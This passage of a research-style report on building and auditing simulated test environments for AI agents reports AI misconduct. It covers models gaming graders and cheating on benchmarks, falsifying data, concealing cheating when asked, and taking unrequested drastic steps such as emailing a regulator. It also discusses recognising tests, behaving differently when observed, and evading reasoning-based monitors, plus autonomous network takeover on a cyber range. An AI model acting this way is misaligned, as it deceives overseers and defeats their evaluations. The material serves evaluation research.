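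| No cloud services | They can take over a network on a company's own premises | How they would do at a company that manages its accounts in the cloud |
| No real users | They can succeed without deceiving anyone | GPT-5.6 Sol would fail where it could deceive staff |
| A router error | They can take over the research network from a favourable starting position | They can get in from outside first |

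The lack of defenders is the test's most serious limitation for predicting real attacks. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took 42.6 hours or longer, which would give an alert security team most of two working days to notice the attack and cut off access. GPT-6.2 Astra would often finish overnight. The test can't show whether defenders would have detected either model, since a model that recognizes the test as undefended has no reason to avoid detection. An agent facing defenders might also work more slowly and carefully, so the measured times may not apply to real attacks.

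AISI switched off the Windows protections because they did not work well inside the range's virtual machines. This is an ordinary case of limited fidelity, and how much it matters depends on whether the agents' routes would have run into those protections. The transcripts could show this for the routes the agents took, but not whether an agent that met the protections would have found another way in the many hours both models had.

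The lack of users and cloud services could bias the result in either direction. Employees make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, but they also notice odd behaviour on their computers. Cloud providers add protections but also give attackers more places to try. AISI notes that a company without cloud services is unusual today. Zero Energy also lacks the forgotten machines and old accounts that accumulate in most real networks, and their absence probably makes it harder to break into.

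These omissions matter more for claims about what Sol cannot do than for the claim that Astra can take over such a network, because Sol's failures are evidence only about the routes that the range offers. In the July runs, Sol looked for help outside the range, and it would have had more to find at a real company.

The router error was a mistake in the part of the network that had been modelled, not an omission. It let an agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, the intended first obstacle. Expert review of the security design had not prevented it. The later stages were still difficult, and Sol failed them or never reached them. If all three models worked on the same faulty network, their ranking still holds. A few runs with a corrected router would show whether Astra can also complete the first stage.

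Tests on real software support the same ranking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, and neither model solved any in the highest tier. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra therefore may not have beaten Zero Energy with every protection switched on, though GPT-6.2 Astra might do better.

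Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. That inference relies on knowledge from outside the range, and it is reasonable for companies that have weaker protections than Zero Energy's and nobody watching for intruders. The range has not yet tested whether AI can get past a good security team, which is the most important defence for a company that has one.

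## Missing details that show an agent it is being tested

A gap in a test environment can distort the result even if the agent never needs what is missing. At the simulated refund desk, the agent may notice that there are no earlier requests on file, every passenger record is complete and correctly spelled, no tool ever times out, and the payments department answers a difficult question within a second. None of these details affects whether a customer qualifies for a refund, but a capable agent can infer from them that the airline doesn't exist. This is called simulation awareness, and it is why AISI could not say how far Astra's attacks predict its conduct on real networks.

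Most research measures evaluation awareness, the broader ability to recognise a test whether or not the environment is simulated. For example, SWE-bench runs real code, but a model can still recognise its problems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates signs in the environment, such as odd replies from a tool, from signs in the task itself. Designers can improve the environment, but some dangerous behaviour is possible only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model could suspect a test however realistic the environment is.

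Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it expects no real consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that a model may also fail on purpose to hide an ability, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### Why a low p no longer limits the error

The p × Δ bound assumes that the agent sees the same things at the simulated and the real desk until its first unmodelled action, and so behaves the same way. An opening screen with no earlier requests breaks this assumption before the agent acts. Suppose an agent never gives out another passenger's travel plans when it thinks the desk is simulated, but does so in 5% of runs at a real one. In 1,000 simulated runs, it uses only the six working tools. The tester records a p of zero and concludes that the measured leak rate of 0% is correct,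 but it is five percentage points too low.

The longer bound, Δ × (p + Tε), does allow for such differences if the tester counts the opening screen as a reply, because ε measures how much simulated replies differ from real ones. But if the simulated and real opening screens always differ, ε is 1 and the bound rules out nothing.

Signs that reveal a test don't affect its results if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on them. In Jakobi's terms, they are implementation aspects, features of the simulation with no real-world counterpart. An agent that is base set exclusive relies only on features the simulation shares with the real world, so it would ignore these signs. The tester therefore needs to know whether the agent can recognise the test and whether it then acts differently.

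### How often models recognise a test

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions, chosen for that model from a list of 20 to bring out its ability. One question was whether the interaction seems to have arisen naturally, for example through informal phrasing.

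The benchmark uses a measure called AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The style of the transcripts affects these scores. Every model that judged transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 found them more like real use than those by other models, so the scores may partly reflect which model wrote the transcript.

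Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognize a test when asked as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. The lower limit is how often the model mentions its suspicion in its written reasoning without being asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also measured "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

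| Source of the transcript | Called a test when asked | Stated suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 can recognise tests far more often than it mentions them. In the tests for cheating, it said it suspected a test in about one run in 80, but when asked, it identified every transcript as a test.

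The first column also shows that a general bound can guarantee little. If a detector flags nearly 100% of test runs and 5% of real ones, the total variation distance between the two is at least about 95 percentage points. A guarantee based only on that distance must allow for an error of at least about 95% of Δ. The actual error may be far smaller, since the model may behave the same way in both. The comparison also mixes different kinds of work, because the real conversations exclude coding agents while several of the tests are coding tasks.

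GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious format cues to recognize tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Removing these cues may not help for long. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models depend less on format and more on context, which is harder for a designer to correct.

### Stated suspicion and behaviour

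OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra often suspected a test and there was little time for testing.

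A correlation between suspicion and good behaviour would not show whether one causes the other, because a clumsy scenario can cause both. Suppose a stranger at the refund desk demands a celebrity's travel plans in his first message. The agent suspects a test and refuses, but the request is so blatant that it might have refused even without suspecting a test.

OpenAI tries to identify whether thoughts about oversight led to a model's good behaviour by having another model read its reasoning. It acknowledges that this method doesn't establish causation, because it depends on interpreting what the model wrote. The method also becomes less reliable as models write down less of their thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

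### Experiments that make the test more realistic

A stronger design varies the realism of the environment and observes the effect. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and all the tools. In the improved version, the auditor drafted four possible actions at each turn and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picked the action that looked most like real use.

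The researchers ran 149 scenarios on four models. To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation, and counted how often it chose the audit as the more realistic of the two. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

| Model tested | Realism before | Realism after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
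| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

Recognising the test may not explain why three of the models behaved better in the original scenarios, because the revisions also made the scenarios longer, more gradual and less blatant. In the original versions, the auditor often announced a harmful purpose and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised ones, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and Sonnet went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Subtler requests could increase compliance even in a model that never considers whether it is being tested.

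GPT-5.5's result has more to do with what the scenarios included. Much of its concerning behaviour in the original scenarios was drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no human it could reach. The more realistic scenarios included someone to contact, and GPT-5.5 raised the matter with that person instead. The lack of a contact therefore partly explains its earlier behaviour.

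Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried a change that alters the original scenario less. For coding tasks, they ran the tested model inside real agent software such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions matched those in actual use. Realism rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the other four models still chose the audit over a real session at most 3% of the time.

The study also compared its realistic audits with longer audits that had more branches and used a similar amount of computing. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour, though their transcripts were less realistic. The researchers write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible might therefore do better to run more attempts than to make the environment more realistic. That advice would have to change if models start to adapt their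 behaviour to tests.

Anthropic's replays of its cyber incidents come closer to isolating the effect of realism, because they kept most of the original run and added clues that the target was real. Mythos 5 persisted in those replays, which at least shows that signs of a real target don't always stop an agent.

### Changing the model's internal sense of being tested

Researchers can also alter the model instead of the test. They give it examples of tests and of real use, record the activations between its layers, and look for a direction in which the two groups differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

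Finding a direction in a model's activations that separates tests from real use shows only that the model contains the distinction. To find out whether the distinction affects behaviour, researchers add or subtract the direction while the model works on the same prompt, a technique called steering. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues, and by Anthropic in which steering or removing such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour. These experiments are the best evidence that recognising a test can itself change behaviour, because the scenario stays the same.

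Steering is still not quite a clean experiment, because the steering direction may also capture other differences between tests and real use, such as exam-style wording or a blatant request, and changing those could alter the model's behaviour too. A useful control is to add a random direction of the same size and see whether the behaviour changes as much. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

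### Environments built from recorded work

A developer can build a test environment from real work instead of inventing realistic clutter. OpenAI did this before releasing Astra, using 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last request and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn to replace the original agent's.

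| Part of the environment | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The employee's requests and all earlier turns | the record |
| Files and code | reconstructed from the record |
| Instructions and agent software | the versions in actual use |
| Tool replies during the new turn | a language model, which could run code in the reconstructed files |
| The employee's reaction to the new turn | not included |

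A monitor then checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at this severity or higher. If the flags are independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

The simulation was hard, but not impossible, to tell from the original. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mixture of models in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

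The suspicions Astra voiced about being tested are unlikely to explain why it was flagged for severe actions less often than Sol. To close the gap, Astra would have had to hold back from a severe action in 39 of the roughly 5,200 tasks where it voiced suspicion, a rate of 0.75%, which is more than five times Sol's overall rate. It is harder to rule out unvoiced suspicion or a weakness in the monitor. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, so it may have missed some of Astra's misconduct if Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

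### What a replay leaves out

The tool replies are the weak point of this method, because the record contains only replies to the earlier agent's actions. Williams and colleagues tested how much additional material helps, using about 120,000 Codex runs. The language model that simulated the tools received the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services. With this material, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%.

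The original run is less useful once the new agent takes a substantially different path. Suppose a developer replays a day at the refund desk on which the old agent gave a customer a voucher. The simulator can copy the recorded reply if the new agent looks up the same booking, but it has to invent a reply if the agent writes to the payments department instead. The more the new agent differs from the old one, the more of its run the simulator has to invent, and testers most need to understand the runs that differ most.

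Every replay also starts from a situation that an earlier agent reached, so the agent being tested can't make different choices in the preceding turns. The simulation then stops before the user can object or ask for something else. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials on ChatGPT conversations, but this result is less reassuring for agents that work alone for hours.

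OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Neither Astra nor Sol was flagged at the highest severity, which is for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. The absence of such flags in 54,218 tasks rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of task in the sample.

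### Situations that nobody can stage

Testers may never be able to fake some situations convincingly. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Rein quotes an argument based on the fact that some things are easier to check than to produce. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and compare the result with a published number, but finding the primes from that number may be beyond any existing computer. An agent that misbehaved only after seeing the right primes would pass every test, because no tester could show them to it. Its conclusion is that models are bound to be better at recognising a fake than testers are at producing one.

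Rein asks where this guarantee comes from, since for many problems checking is as hard as producing. This is a good objection to the general claim, because a tester can copy a real customer's message exactly, and no agent, however intelligent, will find a flaw in the copy. But the argument still holds if only a few situations can't be copied. *distinguishing test from training*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that makes extraordinarily skilful trades and sees a billion intelligent trades in response a day later. Testers could fake a billion trades, but they could hardly make them all intelligent.

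For most purposes, a test only has to look as untidy as real use, which often looks like a test itself. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, largely because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also behave well in those conversations. A simulated refund desk can therefore give a fair picture of the agent's ordinary conduct if it raises suspicion as often as a real one does, and in the same kinds of conversation.

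Matching tests to today's traffic fails for an agent that waits for unmistakable proof that a situation is real, and for tasks with no real counterpart to copy. For example, nobody has a record of an agent with a genuine chance to take over its developer's computers, so this method can't assure a tester that an agent would never take such a chance, however rare.

Even a model that is very good at detecting tests will probably make mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a deceptive model would therefore have a slightly higher probability of catastrophic behaviour in tests than a harmless one, though testers might never see it happen. If such a model mistook a test for reality once in a million runs, 54,218 tests would have only about a 5% chance of catching it. The paper proposes estimating that small probability instead of waiting for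 the event, and notes that the estimate would not have to be perfectly accurate to tell the two models apart.

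## Checking what an environment covers

The p × Δ bound holds only if the tester recognises every unmodelled action, and silent failures like those in Voroshilov's sandbox are easy to miss. Testers can look for gaps before, during and after a test, and then estimate how much they still haven't seen.

### Listing what the real setting allows

The list of possible actions should come from the real setting, because a list based on the simulation contains only what its designers remembered to include. At the refund desk, a tester could read the clerks' manual, watch them work for a week, and check whether the simulation reproduces the consequences of each action they take.

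| Action at the real desk | What the simulation does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | Applies the airline's rules | modelled |
| Find a booking by email address | Returns an empty list | accepted but wrong |
| Write to the payments department | Accepts the message, but nobody reads it | accepted but unmodelled |
| Telephone the customer's bank | Offers no telephone | absent |
| Check next week that the refund arrived | Never moves the clock | absent |

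The unmodelled-action rate, p, does not count actions the agent has no tool for, such as phoning the bank, so only a list like this one will reveal those gaps.

For open-ended tools, the tester can list the possible recipients and what each could do in response, since nobody can list every message an agent might send or every command it might type. An agent using the refund desk's mail tool might write to the payments department, a supervisor, another airline or the customer's bank, and the tester can decide which of these to simulate.

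The grader needs a similar list of outcomes. In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend that an answer key contain every final state a successful agent could reach, and that the grader also check data unrelated to the task. If the airline's policy allows either a card refund or a bank transfer, the grader should accept both, and it should fail an agent that also cancels someone else's flight. Zhu and colleagues compiled the checklist from their own experience, published reports of faults and 17 widely used benchmarks.

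### Solving the task by the intended route

A failure counts against an agent only if the task is solvable. To check this, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a program that carries out a known solution. At the refund desk, a script could open the booking, cancel it and refund the card. The tester would then confirm that the grader passes the result.

A script doesn't read the instructions, so it would still succeed if they left out something the agent needs, as AISI's faulty prompt did. Catching such faults requires a person or an agent to solve the task while seeing only what the tested agent will see. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give a language model up to four attempts at each task and exclude any task it never solves. That suits their purpose of repairing graders, but in a test of ability it would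 also remove tasks that are merely hard.

Language models can also look for contradictions without running anything. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and environment set-up. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. Nine subject experts had helped review that benchmark, but the models found 12 defects that its creators later confirmed. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. The method isn't meant for open-ended conversations, so it would not replace a check of the simulated customer.

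*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault. The share was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks. One example of a fault in the environment is an instruction to examine a project's history with a program that the environment doesn't include.

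Nobody has confirmed most of these findings. The best evidence of their accuracy comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 problems. The audit found 14 of these in full and another three in part. It also reported faults that the maintainers had not fixed. The researchers checked 11 of those by hand, and eight were fully correct. An automated audit can therefore produce a good list of suspected faults, but it may miss a large share of the real ones.

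### Agents that ought to fail

A tester should also run agents that ought to fail. The simplest does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that recites the entire database to the customer would pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the grader for those tasks only checks whether the expected text appears in the reply. A stricter grader could give credit for leaving a booking unchanged only if the agent explains the relevant rule.

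An agent that acts at random shows how often guessing can pass a task. If a task at the refund desk can end in a refund, a voucher or a refusal, and the agent picks one blindly, it will pass about a third of the time. Random calls also produce combinations that nobody thought to try, which may expose crashes and empty replies. But a random agent rarely gets beyond the early steps of a long task, so its failure on such a task is weak evidence that the later steps are sound.

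The most revealing of these agents is one told to find flaws. Zhong and colleagues gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass each one without solving it. The models could see the task description but not the grading program. They passed 323 tasks (16%) this way. A language model judged whether each passing run had avoided solving the task, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 of the 323 tasks by hand.

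One task was to set up a virtual display for taking screenshots. The grader checked only whether the system reported a display, and the agents found three unrelated ways to make it report one that didn't exist. Blocking one of these methods would have left the other two available.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that studies a benchmark's code, lists its weaknesses and builds an agent that exploits them using only actions an ordinary agent could take during the test. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

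The one benchmark that both studies tested is an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. Zhong and colleagues found that agents could cheat on 13 of its tasks (15%), while BenchJack could cheat on nearly all of them. Agents that see only a task description tend to find weaknesses in that task, whereas BenchJack reads the code that all the tasks share, where one weakness can be enough to pass every task. Both figures therefore depend on what information was available to the system looking for flaws, as well as on the benchmark itself.

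Most of these flaws are errors in scoring. To find gaps in the environment itself, a tester has to give the flaw-seeking agent a different goal. At the refund desk, the agent could try to get refunds that the policy forbids or look for replies that no real airline would give.

Ordinary agents don't necessarily exploit a flaw, but some do. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

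### What repairs achieved

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known weaknesses. They found an error in how one type of attack was scored. The grader looked for a certain command in a log but did not check that the command had run, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. They also found a gap in the environment. In another type of attack, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but a missing network restriction let the agent contact the server itself. The researchers noticed because agents passed this test every time in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after they closed this route. The repaired benchmark was released as *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

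Environments can also develop gaps after a check. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the browser section, which lowered one agent's measured performance there by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released.

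Closing one flaw often leaves others open. When Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, nearly all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of tasks it could cheat on by more than half. These four benchmarks kept the agent well separated from the grader, and up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on all of them and to zero on two. The researchers concluded that only a redesign would help where the agent and the grader share an environment.

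Zhong and colleagues automated the whole cycle with three agents. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer changes the grader to block whatever worked, and a solver confirms that honest solutions still pass. The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The researchers then attacked the repaired graders with stronger models.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
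|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, was the easier case because its tasks share one grading program, so a single good repair protects them all. The Terminal-Bench graders differ from task to task, and many of the published exploits still worked.

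Repairs can also introduce new faults. For KernelBench, the researchers saved computing time by using a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution didn't use a particular legitimate method of compiling code, so the researchers had no warning when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. A tester who tightens the rules at the refund desk should then try several different legitimate solutions, not just the reference solution.

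### Replaying recorded calls

If the real setting keeps a log of requests and replies, the tester can send the same requests to the simulation and compare the replies, as MCP-Persona did with its copies of office tools. The tester has to load the data as it stood before each request and compare the resulting state as well as the reply.

Suppose the airline supplies 500 recorded tool calls. The simulation gives the recorded answer to 470, rejects 20 as unsupported, and gives a different answer to the other 10. The rejections are gaps in coverage. The wrong answers are fidelity errors, which are more urgent to fix because they would look like normal replies in a test.

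As with OpenAI's replays of coding work, the records cover only what people and earlier agents did, so a high match rate is weak evidence about an agent that works differently.

### Logging and reading the runs

During the test, the environment should log every request it can't answer as the real setting would. Some cases are easy to record automatically, such as a call to an unsupported tool or a message to an address with no simulated recipient. If a language model answers the calls, the log should also mark which replies are based on stored data and which the model made up.

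The environment has to produce the log, because agents' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. According to CyberScoop, AISI reported in July 2026 that all the models it had tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

After the test, someone has to read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise reviewers to decide first what they want to establish, then confirm that the logs contain everything they need. They call missing context the most common obstacle. Reviewers should start with a broad question, narrow it to specific conditions as they read, and check that the resulting criteria work.

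Language models make this practical for large numbers of runs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a language-model tool to search its past evaluations. The tool found agents that had obtained solutions and others that had exploited the grader, and people confirmed each case. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies a similar check to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, before interpreting any scores.

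Reading can also expose faults in the software around the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had finished evaluating one of the agents supplied with τ-bench before discovering that the worked examples in the agent's instructions included real test tasks. It had to remove that agent's results.

The tester can then sort the runs by whether their results depended on a gap. Suppose the tester runs 200 trials of the refund desk, 140 of them pass, and 20 contain an unmodelled action.

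| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No unmodelled action | 132 | 48 |
| Unmodelled action that made no difference | 5 | 7 |
| Result depended on an unmodelled action | 3 | 5 |

An unmodelled action doesn't change a run's result if, for example, the agent writes to the payments department after it has already refunded the wrong passenger. Before the sorting, the tester can be certain of only the 132 passes without an unmodelled action. Each of the 20 affected runs could be a pass or a failure, so the true success rate is between 66% and 76%. After the sorting, 137 passes are certain and eight runs remain doubtful, so the range narrows to 68.5% to 72.5%.

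This gain depends on the reviewers' judgement. In uncertain cases, the tester can restart the run just before the unmodelled action and give a different reply. If the agent passes when the payments department approves and fails when the department refuses, the run belongs in the bottom row.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Even perfect logs record only the unmodelled actions the agent has taken so far. Suppose that in nine of the 20 runs the agent wrote to the payments department, and in five it asked the customer to ring his bank. In each of the other six, it did something it did in no other run, such as messaging another airline. The tester wants to know how often future runs will include an action that isn't on this list.

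The six kinds that appeared once provide an estimate. Imagine taking each of the 200 runs in turn and pretending that it came last. It would have brought a new kind of action only if that kind appeared in none of the other 199 runs. Exactly six kinds meet this condition, so the 200 imaginary last runs contain six new kinds between them, an average of 6/200 = 0.03 per run. In general the estimate is

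f₁ / n,

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared in exactly one of them.

The algebra gives the same result. Let qᵢ be the probability that a run contains kind i. That kind is new in run n if it appears there and in none of the n − 1 earlier runs, so the expected number of new kinds in run n is

Σ qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A kind appears exactly once in n runs if it turns up in any one of them and is absent from the rest, so the expected value of f₁ is

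Σ n qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing this by n gives the first expression. For the run after the last one, each term is multiplied by another factor of 1 − qᵢ, which is close to 1 for any rare kind.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good–Turing estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, a software testing method in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Each input is treated as an animal caught, and each new behaviour it triggers as a species. The estimate then gives the chance that the next input will trigger a new behaviour, and the tester can use this to judge whether it's worth continuing.

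A run can contain several new kinds of unmodelled action, so the refund desk's 0.03 is the expected number of new kinds in the next run. The chance of seeing at least one is no higher than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that if no input has caused an error so far, an error would be something new, so its probability can't exceed that of discovering something new. Similarly, if none of the unmodelled actions so far has been harmful, the chance that the next run contains a harmful one of a new kind is at most about 3%.

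The estimate can help the tester decide what to build next. Adding a payments department and a bank to the simulation would deal with 14 of the 20 affected runs, which should lower p from 10% to about 3%. Adding the six rare kinds of action as well would probably lower p only slightly further, because most of the remaining 3% likely comes from actions the tester hasn't seen yet.

The estimate is rough when the sample is small. Böhme cites a proof that the average squared error is below 1/n. For 200 inputs, the typical error could therefore be as high as seven percentage points, more than double the estimate, though it is usually smaller. If the number of kinds seen only once varies as counts of rare, independent events do, a count of six is consistent with an average from about 2 to 13, or 0.01 to 0.065 new kinds per run.

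The result also depends on how the tester groups actions into kinds. If the tester treated every differently worded message as a separate kind, all 20 would be one-offs and the estimate would rise to 0.1. A sensible rule is to count two actions as the same kind if the same addition to the simulation would handle both.

Repeated attempts at the same task can make the estimate too low. Suppose the 200 runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and every unmodelled action turns up in all four attempts at its task. No kind would then appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero however many kinds there were. A tester who wants an estimate for new tasks should count the kinds that appear in only one task and divide by 50.

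### When nothing has happened

If an agent takes no unmodelled action in 200 runs, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but that doesn't prove it never will. If an event has probability q in each run, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that the data still allow at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. With only ten runs, the rule gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

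After 200 runs without a wrong payment, the upper limit on the rate of wrong payments is 1.5%. If one wrong payment could cost the airline $10,000, the tester still can't rule out an average loss of $150 per run. To bring that below $10, the tester would need 3,000 clean runs.

The rule also gives the number of recorded calls a replay needs. If the simulation matches all of 300 recorded calls, its error rate on calls of that kind could still be 1%. Over a 20-step run, that could put the score off by up to 20 percentage points. Reducing this to two points takes 3,000 matching calls.

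Both the rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that the runs are independent and resemble the ones the tester wants to predict. If the 200 clean runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the agent behaves the same way on every attempt at a task, the tester has only 50 observations and the limit for a new task is about 6%. Runs are also not independent if an agent leaves messages for later runs, as one did in AISI's July tests.

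### Coverage measures from automated driving

Statistical estimates concern what an agent will do in situations like those in the test. Developers of self-driving cars also try to measure whether they have tested enough situations. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reviews several ways to do this.

- Situation coverage compares the situations in the tests with those a vehicle will meet on the road.
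- Scenario coverage measures how much of the space of possible scenarios the tests fill. Some versions relate this to the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to handle, such as motorways in dry weather.
- Another measure counts the different sequences of manoeuvres by other road users, such as a car that overtakes, cuts in and brakes.
- Measures based on parameter values look at how well the tests cover quantities such as speeds and distances.

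A tester could build a similar grid for the refund desk. Four types of request, three types of ticket and three payment states (completed, pending and blocked) give 36 combinations. If the tests include 27 of them, coverage is 75%. Adding whether the customer's card has expired doubles the grid to 72 combinations, and if every simulated customer has a valid card, the same tests cover only 37.5% of them.

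The percentage therefore depends as much on the chosen variables as on the tests. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that when studies group similar scenarios together, their coverage depends on whether the variables describing each scenario are complete. Other studies in the review take scenarios from police, government and research databases of real accidents, which can include circumstances that designers would not have imagined. For the airline, the equivalent source would be its file of complaints.

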